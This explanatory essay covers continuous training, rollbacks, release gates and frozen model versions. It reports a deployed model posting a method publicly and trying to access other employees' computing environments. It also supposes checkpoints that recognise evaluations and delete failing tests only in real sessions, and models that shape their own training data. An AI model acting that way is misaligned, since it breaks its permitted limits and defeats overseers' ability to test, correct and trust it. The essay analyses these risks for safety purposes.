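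Rolling back a model can't always undo what it has already done in the world. A long-running OpenAI model posted publicly on GitHub, where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had leaked a password, a rollback couldn't have undone that either.

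Alignment problems are easier to correct on any update schedule if the developer discloses its updates and can reverse them. Smaller updates help if the total change stays the same, while updating more often brings earlier feedback but leaves less time to observe each version. A developer that can't slow down can still make its model much easier to correct by labelling and keeping each version.

### If a model recognises tests or shapes its training data

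Suppose checkpoint 400 deletes failing tests in both evaluations and real sessions, while checkpoint 401 has learned to recognise evaluations and deletes them only in real sessions. Checkpoint 401 scores better and passes the release gate, and the developer records a successful fix. The change between the two checkpoints may be tiny. A gate that runs nearly five times a day also has more opportunities to select for models that misbehave only outside evaluations than one that runs twice a year.

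Making tests more realistic helps with ordinary faults. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can help with the worst ones, because an AI that believes a fake chance to seize power is real must be weak enough to fool. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they solve it, they can then see the faults it was hiding.

Saved checkpoints would help with such research. Engineers could run an obvious test and a disguised version of it on each checkpoint, and look for the point where the results began to differ. This would work for as long as people could write a disguised test that the model didn't recognise.

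Continuous training raises a related problem, because the model's own behaviour produces the data for its next update. Composer avoided penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits, and nothing suggests it planned to influence its training. A more capable model might do so deliberately, by behaving well in sessions it expected the developer to train on so that training would not change its other habits.

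Training on live sessions makes this strategy harder in one respect, because any session might become training data and the model therefore has to behave well in nearly all of them. That is most of what users want. But the model might still misbehave when a single action mattered more to its goals than any later correction, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers can at least judge each version partly on evidence the model had no role in producing, such as fixed tasks graded by people.

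### If the strongest models stay inside the company

A company has far fewer employees than customers, so rare faults take longer to appear in internal use. But the company can monitor internal use closely and pause it without cutting off paying customers, as OpenAI did in 2026.

OpenAI checked its repair by replaying a small set of sessions in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But it published no rates, and the replays weren't exact, because chance and small differences in the setup could change the model's behaviour. In one of the cases OpenAI rated low-severity, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, which an outside reviewer might have rated as more serious.

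A company that uses its models internally may work through 50 checkpoints between public releases, each only slightly different from the one before, while everyone else sees one large jump. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI lists giving society time to adapt among the benefits of releasing models gradually. It also says it may someday limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has developed. In either case, most people would lose that time to adapt and the chance to find faults that employees had missed. Outside evaluators with access to the intermediate checkpoints could replace some of that scrutiny, though not the experience of millions of users.

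### Combining frequent updates with fixed versions

A developer could keep training every five hours and also freeze a numbered version each month. It would fully evaluate each frozen version, publish the results and let outsiders run it. At the release gate, the developer could also compare new updates with the frozen versions to catch slow declines.

By the end of the month, however, most users would be talking to a model about 146 updates away from the one in the safety report. A better rule would be to freeze a new version whenever the live model's answers differed by a set amount from those of the last frozen version. A developer that changed its model faster would then have to do full evaluations more often.

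Staged rollout gives a new version to a few users first. If a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 should appear about once a day, although somebody still has to notice it.

Week-long trials don't fit a five-hour cycle, because about 34 versions would be on trial at any moment, and at 1% of requests each they would serve a third of all requests. The developer could instead give every checkpoint to one group of volunteers and release one checkpoint a week to everyone else. The volunteers would supply the fresh data that live training needs. But most users would get a week's changes at once, and volunteers may not use the product the way other people do.

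Both designs require the developer to keep old versions. In DORA's survey, the reported benefit of AI to team performance was larger among teams that used rollbacks more often, though DORA notes that relying on rollbacks doesn't directly make software more stable. Rolling back is safe only if the old model lacks the fault. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself too flattering, and a much older model may lack protection against newly discovered jailbreaks. A developer should therefore keep several predecessors and regularly run its current tests on them, so that it knows their faults before it has to restore one in an emergency.

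These precautions cost money and slow improvements, which makes them hard to sustain under competition. In Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional scenario, a company might stop to look for a deeper solution while a less careful rival "would charge ahead". The incentive exists today. A developer that keeps frozen versions running pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to outside researchers and to customers who may never ask for an old model.
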